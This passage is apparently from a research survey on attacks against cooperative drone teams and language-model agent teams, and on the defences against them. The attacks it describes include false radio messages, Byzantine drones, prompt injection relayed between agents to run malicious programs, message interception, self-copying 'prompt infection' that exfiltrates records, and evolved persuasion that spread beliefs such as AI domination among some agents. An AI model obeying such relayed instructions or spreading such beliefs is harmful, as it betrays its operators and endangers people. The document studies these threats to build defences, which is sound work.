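RIAL seemed far more robust. At the same junctions, the new attacks changed at most 2% of the victim's actions and had almost no effect on collisions. But this may be due to the limit on the attacker. Each RIAL message is a pair of numbers that are either 1 or −1, so any two different messages are at least 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by only 1, which is never more than halfway to another valid message. On a digital radio link, an attacker would send a different valid message instead. Standen and colleagues suggest rounding each received message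 to the nearest valid one, but they acknowledge that this would not stop such replacements.

In the location task, several attacks at the lowest frequency helped the victims, raising the team's score from 1.56 to about 2.0. The agents' estimates of which actions were best must therefore have been wrong in some cases, and both new loss functions rely on these estimates.

The study also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's whole system and can intercept and alter its messages, and that the agents have no defences, so its results are best read as a worst case. Authentication would stop this attacker from altering messages in transit. An enemy who captured one drone could still choose when to send false messages, and perhaps to whom, but only from that drone.

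Herald defends against false messages with a component called a verifier. The verifier predicts what a teammate should be reporting, compares this with the actual message, and checks the message against those from other teammates. If the message looks false, Herald discards it and uses a prediction instead.

Hu and colleagues tested the verifier in the corridor battle with 90% of genuine messages lost. Without the verifier, changes chosen using gradients did the most harm and replayed messages the least. Random changes to 10 of a message's 33 fields sometimes raised the win rate above its level without an attack. The false messages always arrived, unlike most genuine ones, and their other 23 fields were true. The verifier restored the agents' performance, even when the attacker had hijacked several of the six. But the researchers trained a separate verifier for each type of false message,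 and none of the attacks was designed to fool it.

### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun and colleagues developed a certified defence called AME (ablated message ensemble). The agent forms every possible group of k messages from those it receives and uses its policy to choose an action for each group. It then takes the most common action or, for continuous actions such as speed, the median.

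For continuous actions, the guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain no false message. If an agent receives nine messages and groups them in pairs, there are 36 possible pairs. With two false messages, 21 of the pairs contain no false message, so the median action lies within the range of actions that those 21 pairs produce. With three false messages, only 15 such pairs remain, and the guarantee no longer applies. No group size k works once half of the messages are false.

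AME requires no extra radio traffic, but the agent in this example has to run its policy 36 times per step. For the five drones, the loss of information is a bigger drawback. Each drone receives four messages, which make six pairs. If one message is false, it appears in three of the pairs, so the pairs without it are not a majority. The drone can therefore combine its own observations with only one teammate's message at a time.

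In simulated games with nine or ten agents, Sun and colleagues trained an attacker to lower one victim's reward. Undefended agents and agents with adversarial training sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. With one or two false messages, the AME defense did about as well as it did without an attack. It still beat the other methods with three false messages, although its guarantee no longer held.

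Other defences offer weaker assurances. The method in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) estimates how reliable each message is, but provides no guarantee of this kind. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the smoothing guarantee from image recognition to the states that neighbouring agents report. This guarantee covers only changes up to a certain size, while a captured drone can send values that are false by any amount.

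### Sharing what the cameras record

Drones can also share what they perceive. A finished detection, with its label, position and confidence score, takes a few dozen bytes, while an uncompressed 1,920 by 1,080 pixel colour image takes about 6.2 million. As a compromise, a drone can send features, the numbers its detector computes partway through analysing an image. The receiver merges these with its own features before it looks for objects, so the team may find a vehicle that no single drone sees clearly.

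A captured drone can send a false detection, such as a tank in an empty field. False features are harder to recognise because they amount to an adversarial example sent by radio. The attacker solves

maximise L(h(z₁, …, zⱼ + δ, …, zₙ), y),

where zⱼ is the captured drone's features, δ the change to them, h the network that merges all the features and finds objects, and y the correct answer. Unlike a printed patch, this attack does not have to work at every height or in every light.

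In 2021, James Tu and colleagues found that a barely noticeable change to the features one agent shared could severely degrade detection, and that the effect weakened as more honest agents contributed. Sun and colleagues tested a simpler form of shared perception, in which agents each looked at part of a handwritten digit and exchanged learned messages about it. Their attacks badly misled undefended agents and those with adversarial training, but agents using AME remained accurate.

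Drones can check each other's detections where their views overlap. Suppose two uncompromised drones have a clear view of the field, and each detects a real tank 90% of the time. If their misses are independent, both would miss a real tank only 1% of the time, so if neither detects one, that is strong evidence against the captured drone's report. The evidence is weaker if smoke or a printed pattern could have hidden the tank from both. However, drones that watch the same field search less ground in total.

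A drone can check the features its teammates send by rerunning its detector with one teammate's features left out each time and looking for objects that appear or vanish. With four teammates, this means five runs instead of one. An object that depends on one teammate's features may still be real, since that teammate may be the only one that can see it. The team should send another drone to look before discarding the report.

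### Byzantine agreement

A captured drone can also send different teammates conflicting messages, so that uncompromised drones calculate different positions and fly apart. Computer scientists call such a drone Byzantine. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which imagines generals around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

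Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and follow the majority, which works whoever the traitor is. In general, tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 members, so five drones can tolerate one liar, but tolerating two takes seven. According to *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022), the network must also be well enough connected that, with one liar, losing any two drones would not split the team.

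The relaying uses a lot of bandwidth. To share its value safely with the other four, a drone sends four messages and each receiver passes the value on to the three others, which makes 16 messages. All five drones doing this takes 80 messages, compared with 20 if they simply exchange values. With seven drones, guarding against two that send false values takes 1,092 messages instead of 42. Radio broadcasts reduce these numbers because one transmission can reach several drones.

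If generals sign their messages and no one can forge or alter another general's signed message, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But a typical 64-byte signature is about three times as long as the 20-byte messages in the Herald tests. The methods that Lamport and colleagues describe also assume that every message arrives, which jamming can prevent.

Agreeing on what a drone reported also doesn't make the report true. If the captured drone sends the same false position to all the honest drones, they will agree on what it said. They still need to combine the reported values in a way that limits that drone's influence, such as by taking the median.

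### Discarding the extremes

W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) is a simpler rule that needs no relaying. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed it for networks where at most F drones send false values. In each round, a drone collects its neighbours' values and discards the F largest of those above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It discards the F smallest of those below its own in the same way, then averages the remaining values with its own.

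Suppose the five drones estimate the vehicle's position along a road, in kilometres, as 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100. The last value comes from the captured drone, and F is 1. The drone whose estimate is 11 discards 100 and 10, and averages 11, 12 and 13 to get 12. A plain mean of all five values would be 29.2.

In the same round, the drones holding 12 and 13 also arrive at 12, and the drone holding 10 arrives at 11.5. After another round, the lowest honest value is 11.875. The gap to 12 shrinks by a factor of four each round but never fully closes. If the vehicle is moving, each extra round also makes the answer more out of date. If a round takes half a second, four rounds take two seconds, and a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time.

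LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the rule keeps honest drones' values within the range of their original estimates. A lying drone can still influence the result inside that range, which matters more when honest estimates vary widely. The rule also does not help against a satellite-navigation spoofer that shifts all the honest drones' positions.

W-MSR can also discard a correct report. If four drones have mistaken a decoy for the vehicle and only the fifth has seen the real one at kilometre 100, the other four discard the fifth drone's report. After one round, the fifth drone's estimate falls to 34, the average of 11, 12, 13 and its own 100. The rule suits quantities that every drone can measure. A sighting by only one drone should go to the planner separately as an unconfirmed report.

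The drones also have to choose F in advance. If F is 1 and two drones falsely report 100, a drone that holds 11 and receives 10 and 12 from its honest teammates discards 10 and only one of the false values. Its new estimate is 41. If F is too high, the drones discard more honest information and need more connections.

LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of eight members in two groups of four. Each member is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other group. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, with F set to 2, every member discards both values from the other group as extreme. The groups therefore never agree, even though no member sends false values.

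To rule this out, LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the network has to be "(F + 1, F + 1)-robust". This means that for any two separate groups of robots, either every member of one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 members of the two groups combined have that many neighbours outside their own group. The condition is both necessary and sufficient when the network is fixed and each liar sends everyone the same value. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) notes that the condition soon becomes impractical to check in large teams.

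*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) shows that agreement is certain if every honest drone always has at least F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours, where n is the number of drones in the team and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. Each drone can check this condition by counting its neighbours.

| Drones in team | Liars tolerated | Neighbours each honest drone needs |
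|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 of 9 |
| 20 | 3 | 13 of 19 |
| 50 | 5 | 30 of 49 |

A team of five drones can tolerate two that send false messages here, compared with one under Byzantine agreement with unsigned messages, because a drone can't send different messages to different teammates. However, each drone must stay within radio range of more than half the team, which limits how widely the team can search. Lee and Panagou's controller steers drones so that they keep enough neighbours without colliding. It assumes that captured drones fly normally and that only their messages are false. Lee and Panagou tested it only in simulation, as Standen, Sun and Hu and their colleagues did with their methods, so these results don't show how the methods would perform over real radios.

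Jamming breaks the links that W-MSR needs. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) points out that with unreliable links, a team can only calculate the probability that its network is robust enough. If each link works 90% of the time, independently, any given drone of the five has at least three neighbours in 95% of rounds. If links work half the time, the figure is 31%, and at the 90% loss rate in the Herald tests it is 0.4%. The honest drones may still agree, since the counting condition is stricter than necessary. Even if jamming keeps them from agreeing, a single captured drone can't pull them towards 100, because the guarantee that their values stay between 10 and 13 holds for any network.

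## Hostile messages between language-model agents

A headquarters can split the planner's work among several language models. In the valley example, an intelligence agent might read captured documents, a terrain agent might compare the two roads, and a drone agent might assign flights. A coordinator would turn their reports into options for the commander. These agents exchange ordinary text, unlike the scout drones, which send each other position estimates.

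A text message can make a claim, give an order and request the use of a tool in a single sentence, and the receiving model processes all of it together. A false position, by contrast, misleads a drone only about where something is. Text is also harder to screen, because software can reject a position 500 km outside the search area but has no simple range check for a paragraph. The receiver may not know who wrote the message. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents often identify each other by role descriptions and the course of the conversation rather than by cryptographic keys. An attacker can therefore pose as a teammate by imitating the way that teammate writes.

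### Requests from a teammate

A model may carry out a request from another agent that it would refuse if the request appeared in a document. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 models run the same malicious program. Seventeen ran it when a user asked directly, and 15 when a retrieved document contained the request. When one agent read the document and passed the request to a second agent that could run commands, all 18 models ran the program, including the three that had refused the request in the document (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4).

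A model counted as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 runs succeeded, so these figures make the models look more vulnerable than they are. The second agent's only job was to carry out its teammate's instructions, so it may have complied more because of that role than because of any general trust in other agents. But dividing the work does create a weakness, because the agent that reads the hostile document can't run the program and passes the request to one that never sees where it came from.

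*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports much lower rates. Attempts to make a group chat of agents reveal a secret mostly failed. In one case an agent revealed it, but the other two did not repeat it. In a system where one agent directed others, sending a prompt once failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five.

### Rewriting messages in transit

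*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who intercepts every message sent to one agent in a team. The attacker's language model reads each message, judges whether its earlier changes have moved the team towards the attacker's goal, and writes a replacement. The attacker knows the task but not the team's layout or models. All the agents, including the attacker's, ran on GPT-4o.

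The attack produced a particular wrong answer to a biology question 93.1% of the time in a chain of three agents, and 43.9% of the time in a group of three that could all talk to each other. It slipped an unwanted function into a piece of code at least 90% of the time in both layouts. Agents seem to challenge a teammate's wrong answer more readily than an addition that leaves the rest of the work intact. A planning cell might likewise be more likely to accept an extra clause in a sound plan than a changed recommendation.

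The attack's success also depended on the victim's place in the speaking order. In the fully connected group, the success rate on biology questions rose from 43.9% when the attacker intercepted messages to the second speaker to 95.3% when it intercepted messages to the last. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) describes an attack model trained to split its goal into smaller aims and pursue them over several rounds, which should make each altered message less conspicuous. Authentication tags like those for drone radio would stop both attackers, since neither holds an agent's key.

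### Persuasion by a compromised agent

A compromised agent has a valid key and can try to persuade its teammates. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared coding project and secretly instructed one of them to spread a belief by private message. They had another model rewrite the instructions over many generations and kept the versions that spread the belief best. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly argued for the belief.

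Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the cause of protecting whales and started a project for it. A belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In a test with a belief in one country's supremacy, an agent recorded in its memory that it had aligned project files and two teammates with the belief.

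Few agents adopted a belief when the compromised agent could reach only one teammate, which was connected to the rest. But the attack instructions had evolved in a fully connected team, so an attacker who prepared for this layout might do better. A short warning about self-spreading ideas, placed in each agent's standing instructions, gave almost complete protection, though an attacker could try to evolve instructions that overcome it.

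### Text that copies itself

Hostile text can also spread by telling each agent to copy it into the next message, without persuading the agents of anything. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested such text with added tasks for agents with different tools. One agent could add private records to the text, and another could send them to the attacker. When the attack had other goals, the last agent left the hostile text out of its answer, so the user saw nothing unusual.

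The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now old. The success rate was about 20% lower when each agent saw only part of the message history than when all agents shared it, because a single agent that failed to copy the text stopped it from spreading further. Text that did not copy itself rarely spread beyond two agents.

In a simulated town where agents talked in random pairs, a hostile message spread from one agent to the whole population in an average of 4.7 rounds with 10 agents and about 11 rounds with 50. The spread depended on manipulating the agents' memory software so that it rated the message as important. Without that manipulation, the message died out.

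Whether such text keeps spreading depends on R, the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. In a large team, if R is below 1, the spread eventually stops after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured the spread of false content and found an R of 0.86 in a ring and 1.21 in a network where a few agents have most of the links. An R of 0.86 corresponds to about seven agents, more than many planning cells would have.

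### Attacks on perception, communication and reasoning

The most systematic comparison of attacks on agent teams is *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, May 2026). In its test team, a master agent directed six specialists in answering questions about photographs. The attacks altered the images and questions (perception), the exchanges between agents (communication), or the agents' roles, tools and intermediate steps (reasoning). An attack's success rate is the share of questions that the team normally answered correctly but got wrong under attack. The table gives averages for teams using ReAct, a method in which agents alternate between reasoning and acting.

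| Model | Perception | Communication | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.6% | 57.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.9% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 51.2% | 50.2% | 59.2% |
| o1-mini | 44.3% | 42.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 42.9% | 51.9% |

All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. Teams that planned before acting or reviewed their own answers were less vulnerable, but attacks on reasoning still had the highest average success rate with every model. The strongest single attack, which inserted misleading steps into the agents' reasoning, succeeded 78.3% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 65.0% on GPT-4o. It requires writing into an agent's working text, which takes deeper access than sending the agent a message. The ranking therefore measures harm once an attacker has the necessary access, and an enemy may find the weaker attacks easier to carry out.

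The most successful communication attack was usually blocking, which changes who talks to whom so that agents wait for each other in a circle and none of them replies. It ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Against a Qwen2.5-VL-7B team that planned first, blocking succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for planting false shared memories and 53.3% for adding or substituting fake agents. On GPT-4o with planning first, false memories were slightly ahead of blocking (41.8% against 41.5%). A time limit on replies would end the circular wait, but the team would still lack the missing answer.

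### Chains, hierarchies and fully connected teams

Three studies compared team layouts under different attacks or faults. One, by He and colleagues, intercepted messages. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) added agents that made errors. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages in more than 29,000 runs. The faults in this last study were accidental, but a jammer could cause similar ones.

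| Trouble | Measure | Chain | Hierarchy | Flat or fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages | Attack success on biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% |
| Faulty agents | Loss of accuracy, in points | 23.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Message faults | Tasks still completed | 3.3% | 3.2% | 53.0% |

Chains did badly in all three tests. The results for hierarchies conflict, probably because the hierarchies differed. In the test with faulty agents, the top agent saw several answers to the same subtask and could notice one that didn't fit. In the test with message faults, the flat team did better mainly when the lost message carried evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. Its completion rate was then about 66 percentage points higher than the other teams', because the evidence could arrive by another route. When the fault came earlier, the difference was below 0.7 points.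 A hierarchy therefore seems able to contain an error if the top agent receives evidence by more than one route.

Changing to a flat layout fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%. When only part of a message arrived, 76.2% of the resulting failures showed no immediate sign of a problem.

More routes also let false information travel further. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), fully connected teams using GPT-4.1 mini preserved 96% to 100% of the information researchers were tracing, compared with 78% in a branching tree and 50% where several branches converged. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) put one false report into small teams. The average number of agents that adopted it directly rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.67 with five because more agents received it, while the proportion of recipients that adopted it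 stayed at a third.

The model in that test followed the stated reliability of its sources in all 420 decisions. It accepted the false report whenever the sender's score was higher than that of its own information. Following the scores is useful if they are accurate, but an enemy who can change them can get a false report accepted without making it more persuasive.

The problem remains when one central model replaces the team. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a system in which a single model call receives the observations of all the robots and chooses an action for each. Hostile text seen by one robot therefore enters the prompt used to choose the other robots' actions.

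### Signatures, message formats and limits

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured several defences in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, 50 times each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three. Hostile instructions in messages between agents worked 31% of the time. The rate fell to 2.8% when every message carried a signature and a record of its origin, including its author, its task and the agents that had contributed to it. Signing added about 3 milliseconds per message.

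The signature stops outsiders, but an agent that has picked up an instruction from a hostile document still signs its messages with a valid key. In that case, the record of origin helps only if the receiver acts on it, for example by never treating text derived from a captured document as an order. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attacks, so the 2.8% may not hold against an attacker who knows the defence. Lee and Tiwari tested a simpler tag that marks text as written by an agent. The tag was not enough by itself but worked well with other safeguards.

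Fixed message formats limit what an attacker can say. He et al. attacked two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. MetaGPT passes messages along a chain with no step for monitoring or correcting them, and intercepting them succeeded at least 75% of the time, whichever agent was targeted. ChatDev sets a goal and a required output for each phase, and intercepting messages to its chief executive or chief product officer never worked. Intercepting messages to its programmer still succeeded 60% to 69% of the time, because that agent writes the code the attacker wants to change.

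A planning cell could restrict reports to a grid reference, a label from a fixed list, a time and a source number. This format leaves no room for an order, though a report can still contain a false position. Software can also reject reports with missing fields, which would catch some of the silent failures that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found.

Designers can also limit what one agent may ask of another. The intelligence agent could report on roads but not assign flights, and the drone agent could accept tasks only from the coordinator. When Paul and Nandy restricted each agent to the tools its role required, hostile messages still worked 31% of the time, but no agent gained access to another's tools. The limits have to be strict. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that even a tool for testing network connections can be dangerous if it passes its input to a command line.

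Adding filters at each agent's boundary and a monitor for unusual message traffic to these defences reduced the success rate to between 1.2% and 4.6% in each category of attack. The boundary filters alone had no effect against hostile messages between agents.

### Measuring again

None of these defences stops a compromised agent from sending a false report in the correct format. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, studied this problem in a simulated team of robots that measure every cell of a map. Messages are authenticated, and each robot must send the same map to all its neighbours. The robots can expose a lie only by measuring the cell again, which leaves less effort for new cells.

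Suppose that each neighbour j picks reports to recheck at random from at most Eⱼ unconfirmed ones, and makes sⱼ such checks. The chance q that someone rechecks a given report is then at least

q ≥ 1 − Πⱼ(1 − 1/Eⱼ)^sⱼ,

where Π means multiplying over the neighbours. If two neighbours each make three checks among ten reports, q is at least 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

A lie much larger than the measurement noise almost always raises an alarm if someone rechecks it. If each such lie has a 10% chance of being rechecked, ten of them cause about one more alarm than an honest robot would. At 47%, they cause between four and five more. Anand and Pappas proved that when checks are scarce, an attacker limited to a few extra alarms does the most damage by telling rare, very large lies about the cells that teammates are least likely to recheck. When checks are common, small errors hidden in the noise do more damage.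 Late reports are the safest to falsify because teammates have less time to check them.

The honest robots in the experiments were language-model agents. They showed no bias in choosing which reports to recheck, but the number they rechecked was unpredictable. A headquarters would therefore do better to set that number by rule than to leave it to the model.

### Why voting fails

Asking several agents and taking the majority answer takes fewer resources than sending a drone to look. Majority voting works well if the agents' errors are independent. Three models that are each right 82% of the time would then produce a correct majority about 91% of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models with roughly that accuracy and found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between their errors.

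*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average vote when N agents are each right with probability p and their results have a correlation of ρ:

Var = (p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Dividing N by the last factor, 1 + (N − 1)ρ, gives the number of independent voters that would produce the same variance. With ρ = 0.6, three agents are equivalent to 3/2.2 ≈ 1.4 independent ones. Adding more agents cannot raise this number above 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7.

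A vote among agents that share a base model is particularly unreliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also among more accurate models. Using models from different developers helps only partly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on the votes of 28 models, concludes that shared errors leave some risk of a wrong decision however large the committee is.

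A false source shared by several agents can mislead all of them, even if they have nothing else in common. If five agents independently judge a road correctly 90% of the time, their majority is right 99% of the time. If all five rely on one report that is false 10% of the time, the majority is right at most 90% of the time. Byzantine agreement doesn't help against this, just as it didn't with the drones.

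### A planning cell and the nearest military test

Suppose the intelligence agent in the valley reads the forged folder and reports that the southern road is mined. The terrain agent then recommends the northern road, and the drone agent moves its flights there. The coordinator receives three signed messages in the correct format, each from an agent acting within its role, and all three support using the northern road. It can tell only from the record of origin that they all depend on the same folder. The coordinator should count them as one source and ask for a drone to check the southern road before ruling out any option.

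No public test appears to cover hostile messages between agents in a military planning cell. *IFPV* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that writes operational plans and checks them in simulation, but the system is designed to produce better plans, not to resist a compromised agent.

The closest test is the simulated air defence in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026). Four defenders protected an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, and language models chose the tasks on both sides. In one condition, a compromised defender falsified an intruder's position. The researchers compared a team under one commander, a team whose members bid for tasks in an automatic auction, and a team whose members chose independently.

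The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, intruders broke through the commander's team in 22 of 60 episodes with false reports and 15 of 60 without, a rise of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to +27). The rate rose by 5 points for the auction team and 3 for the independent team, and both intervals include zero. The test suggests that a team with a central commander is more vulnerable to false reports than the other two, but it is too small to establish this.

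The choice of model had a clearer effect. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, intruders broke through in 4 of 60 episodes with false reports and 8 of 60 without. With false reports, the breakthrough rate was 30 percentage points lower than with the low-cost model (interval 18 to 42).

The compromised defender sent false data but no hostile instructions, and the simulation paused while a model generated its response. Ullah and colleagues do not claim that the simulation represents a real counter-drone system. Each episode lasted less than a minute, whereas a planning cell keeps notes for weeks. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

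## Combined attacks and the testing of whole systems

Most experiments on military AI test attacks on one part of a system at a time, such as a detector, a radio link or a planner. An enemy can attack several parts at once and choose when to do it. Each part might then pass its own checks while the system as a whole goes wrong.

### Small errors that add up

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that the central weakness of drone teams is that an enemy can make their errors point the same way. Designers expect a team to cope with poor sensors and lost messages because ordinary errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out. Suppose five scout drones each estimate a vehicle's position along a road with a typical random error of 20 metres. The average of the five estimates is typically off by about 20/√5 ≈ 9 metres. If an enemy pushes all five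 estimates 20 metres in the same direction, the average also shifts by 20 metres, and no drone stands out.

The error then moves through the system. A drone's observations shape its beliefs, its beliefs affect which tasks it takes on, and the results of its actions change its later beliefs. According to Imani and Lan, a team can fail because its members' beliefs become inconsistent with each other, even though each member acts sensibly on its own information. Drones might search the same ground twice, miss an area or fly too close to each other. The danger is greatest when the team replans, hands over a task or changes roles.

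For example, two drones might divide a valley along a north–south line, one searching up to it from the west and the other from the east. Spoofing makes the western drone calculate a position 40 metres too far east, so it stops short of the line. The eastern drone calculates a position 40 metres too far west and also stops short. Both report full coverage, but they have left an 80-metre-wide strip unsearched. An alarm set to go off at errors of 50 metres does not go off. The enemy would need to spoof each drone separately, since shifting both the same way would leave no gap at the line.

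Imani and Lan did not test their argument in an experiment, but tests of single layers support parts of it. The road-junction simulations by Standen and colleagues showed how much harm well-timed false messages can do. But Anand and Pappas found that small errors work better for an attacker than large lies only when teammates often recheck each other's reports.

There is also evidence that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker used two language models together. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time. The attacker was misusing the models, however, not deceiving a military team. None of these experiments attacked sensing, messages and planning together, which a full test of Imani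 and Lan's argument would require.

### One attack through the five drones

Suppose the enemy wants a patrol to take the northern road through the valley, where an ambush is waiting. The enemy forges a folder that says the southern road is mined, and digs holes in that road to match. It slowly spoofs the drones' satellite navigation so that the vehicle they are tracking seems 500 metres closer to the northern road. Finally, it makes a captured drone report that the northern road is empty.

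| Enemy's move | Check that could stop it | Assumption that lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Forged folder | Staff ask who found it and where | The holes in the road confirm the folder |
| Holes in the southern road | Engineers probe one of them | The folder explains the holes |
| Spoofed positions | Software compares the camera view with a stored map | Five matching positions are five separate measurements |
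| False report from the captured drone | Another drone flies along the northern road | A valid signature means a true report |

The folder and the holes are the hardest to catch because each seems to confirm the other. In the earlier example, the chance of mines was 10% before the folder arrived, and such a report would turn up 80% of the time if the road were mined and 10% of the time if it were clear. Suppose the drones are five times as likely to see holes on a mined road as on a clear one. A planner that ignores deception multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 8 for the folder and by 5 for the holes, which gives an 82% chance of mines.

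Now suppose that on a clear road such a folder turns up 10% of the time through honest error and 30% of the time because the enemy planted it. If an enemy that plants a folder always digs matching holes, and holes always appear on a mined road, the two pieces of evidence together are only

0.8 / (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 2.5

times as likely on a mined road. The chance of mines is then 22%. Keeping a record of where each statement came from doesn't solve this problem, because the folder and the drone images really did reach headquarters by separate routes. What they share is the enemy who arranged them.

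Separate sensors can also fail together without an enemy attack. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examined the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software relabeled the pedestrian, who was walking with a bicycle, at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement, so it never had enough history to predict that the pedestrian's path would cross the car's.

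Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps tracking an object even when its label changes. Without such software, an enemy might escape tracking by making a vehicle's label keep changing, without having to hide the vehicle.

### DARPA's SABER programme

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a DARPA programme that aims to find out what such attacks do to real equipment. The earlier GARD programme worked on defences. SABER is building a red team that combines physical objects, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian, the programme's manager, laid out a plan with two exercises.

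| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross difficult terrain to reach a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Optical, with thermal optional |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make missions fail more often |

In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder names RACER as the ground vehicle in a question. DARPA does not confirm this in its answer, but says the red team will have to consider several sensors. If the bidder was right, SABER's results will be directly relevant to the RACER robots demonstrated at Fort Knox.

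The red team will work with white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Gray-box means partial knowledge. Hidden-box probably means the team cannot even query the model, since a bidder who asked about access called it "no box". Comparing the four should show how much protection secrecy provides. DARPA also plans to vary how stealthy the attacks are and to count their effect on a human supervisor's decisions.

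The team can attack well before the model runs. Bastian lists eight points of attack, including arranging a scene so that it ends up in training data, tampering with a sensor, corrupting its data link, altering a stored dataset and placing a patch in front of the camera. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

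DARPA will score the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, T and C are also 0.5, and the weights are equal. Then R is 2. If the team learns to prepare the same attack in half the time, R rises to 2.4. That 20% gain would meet the programme's target for the third of four experiments, although the vehicle is no slower than before. A rise in R therefore needs reading alongside the speed itself.

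SABER leaves out much of the attack in the valley. It excludes language models, and DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently, though it did not rule out experiments with swarms. The programme will therefore produce little evidence about forged documents or about false messages within a team.

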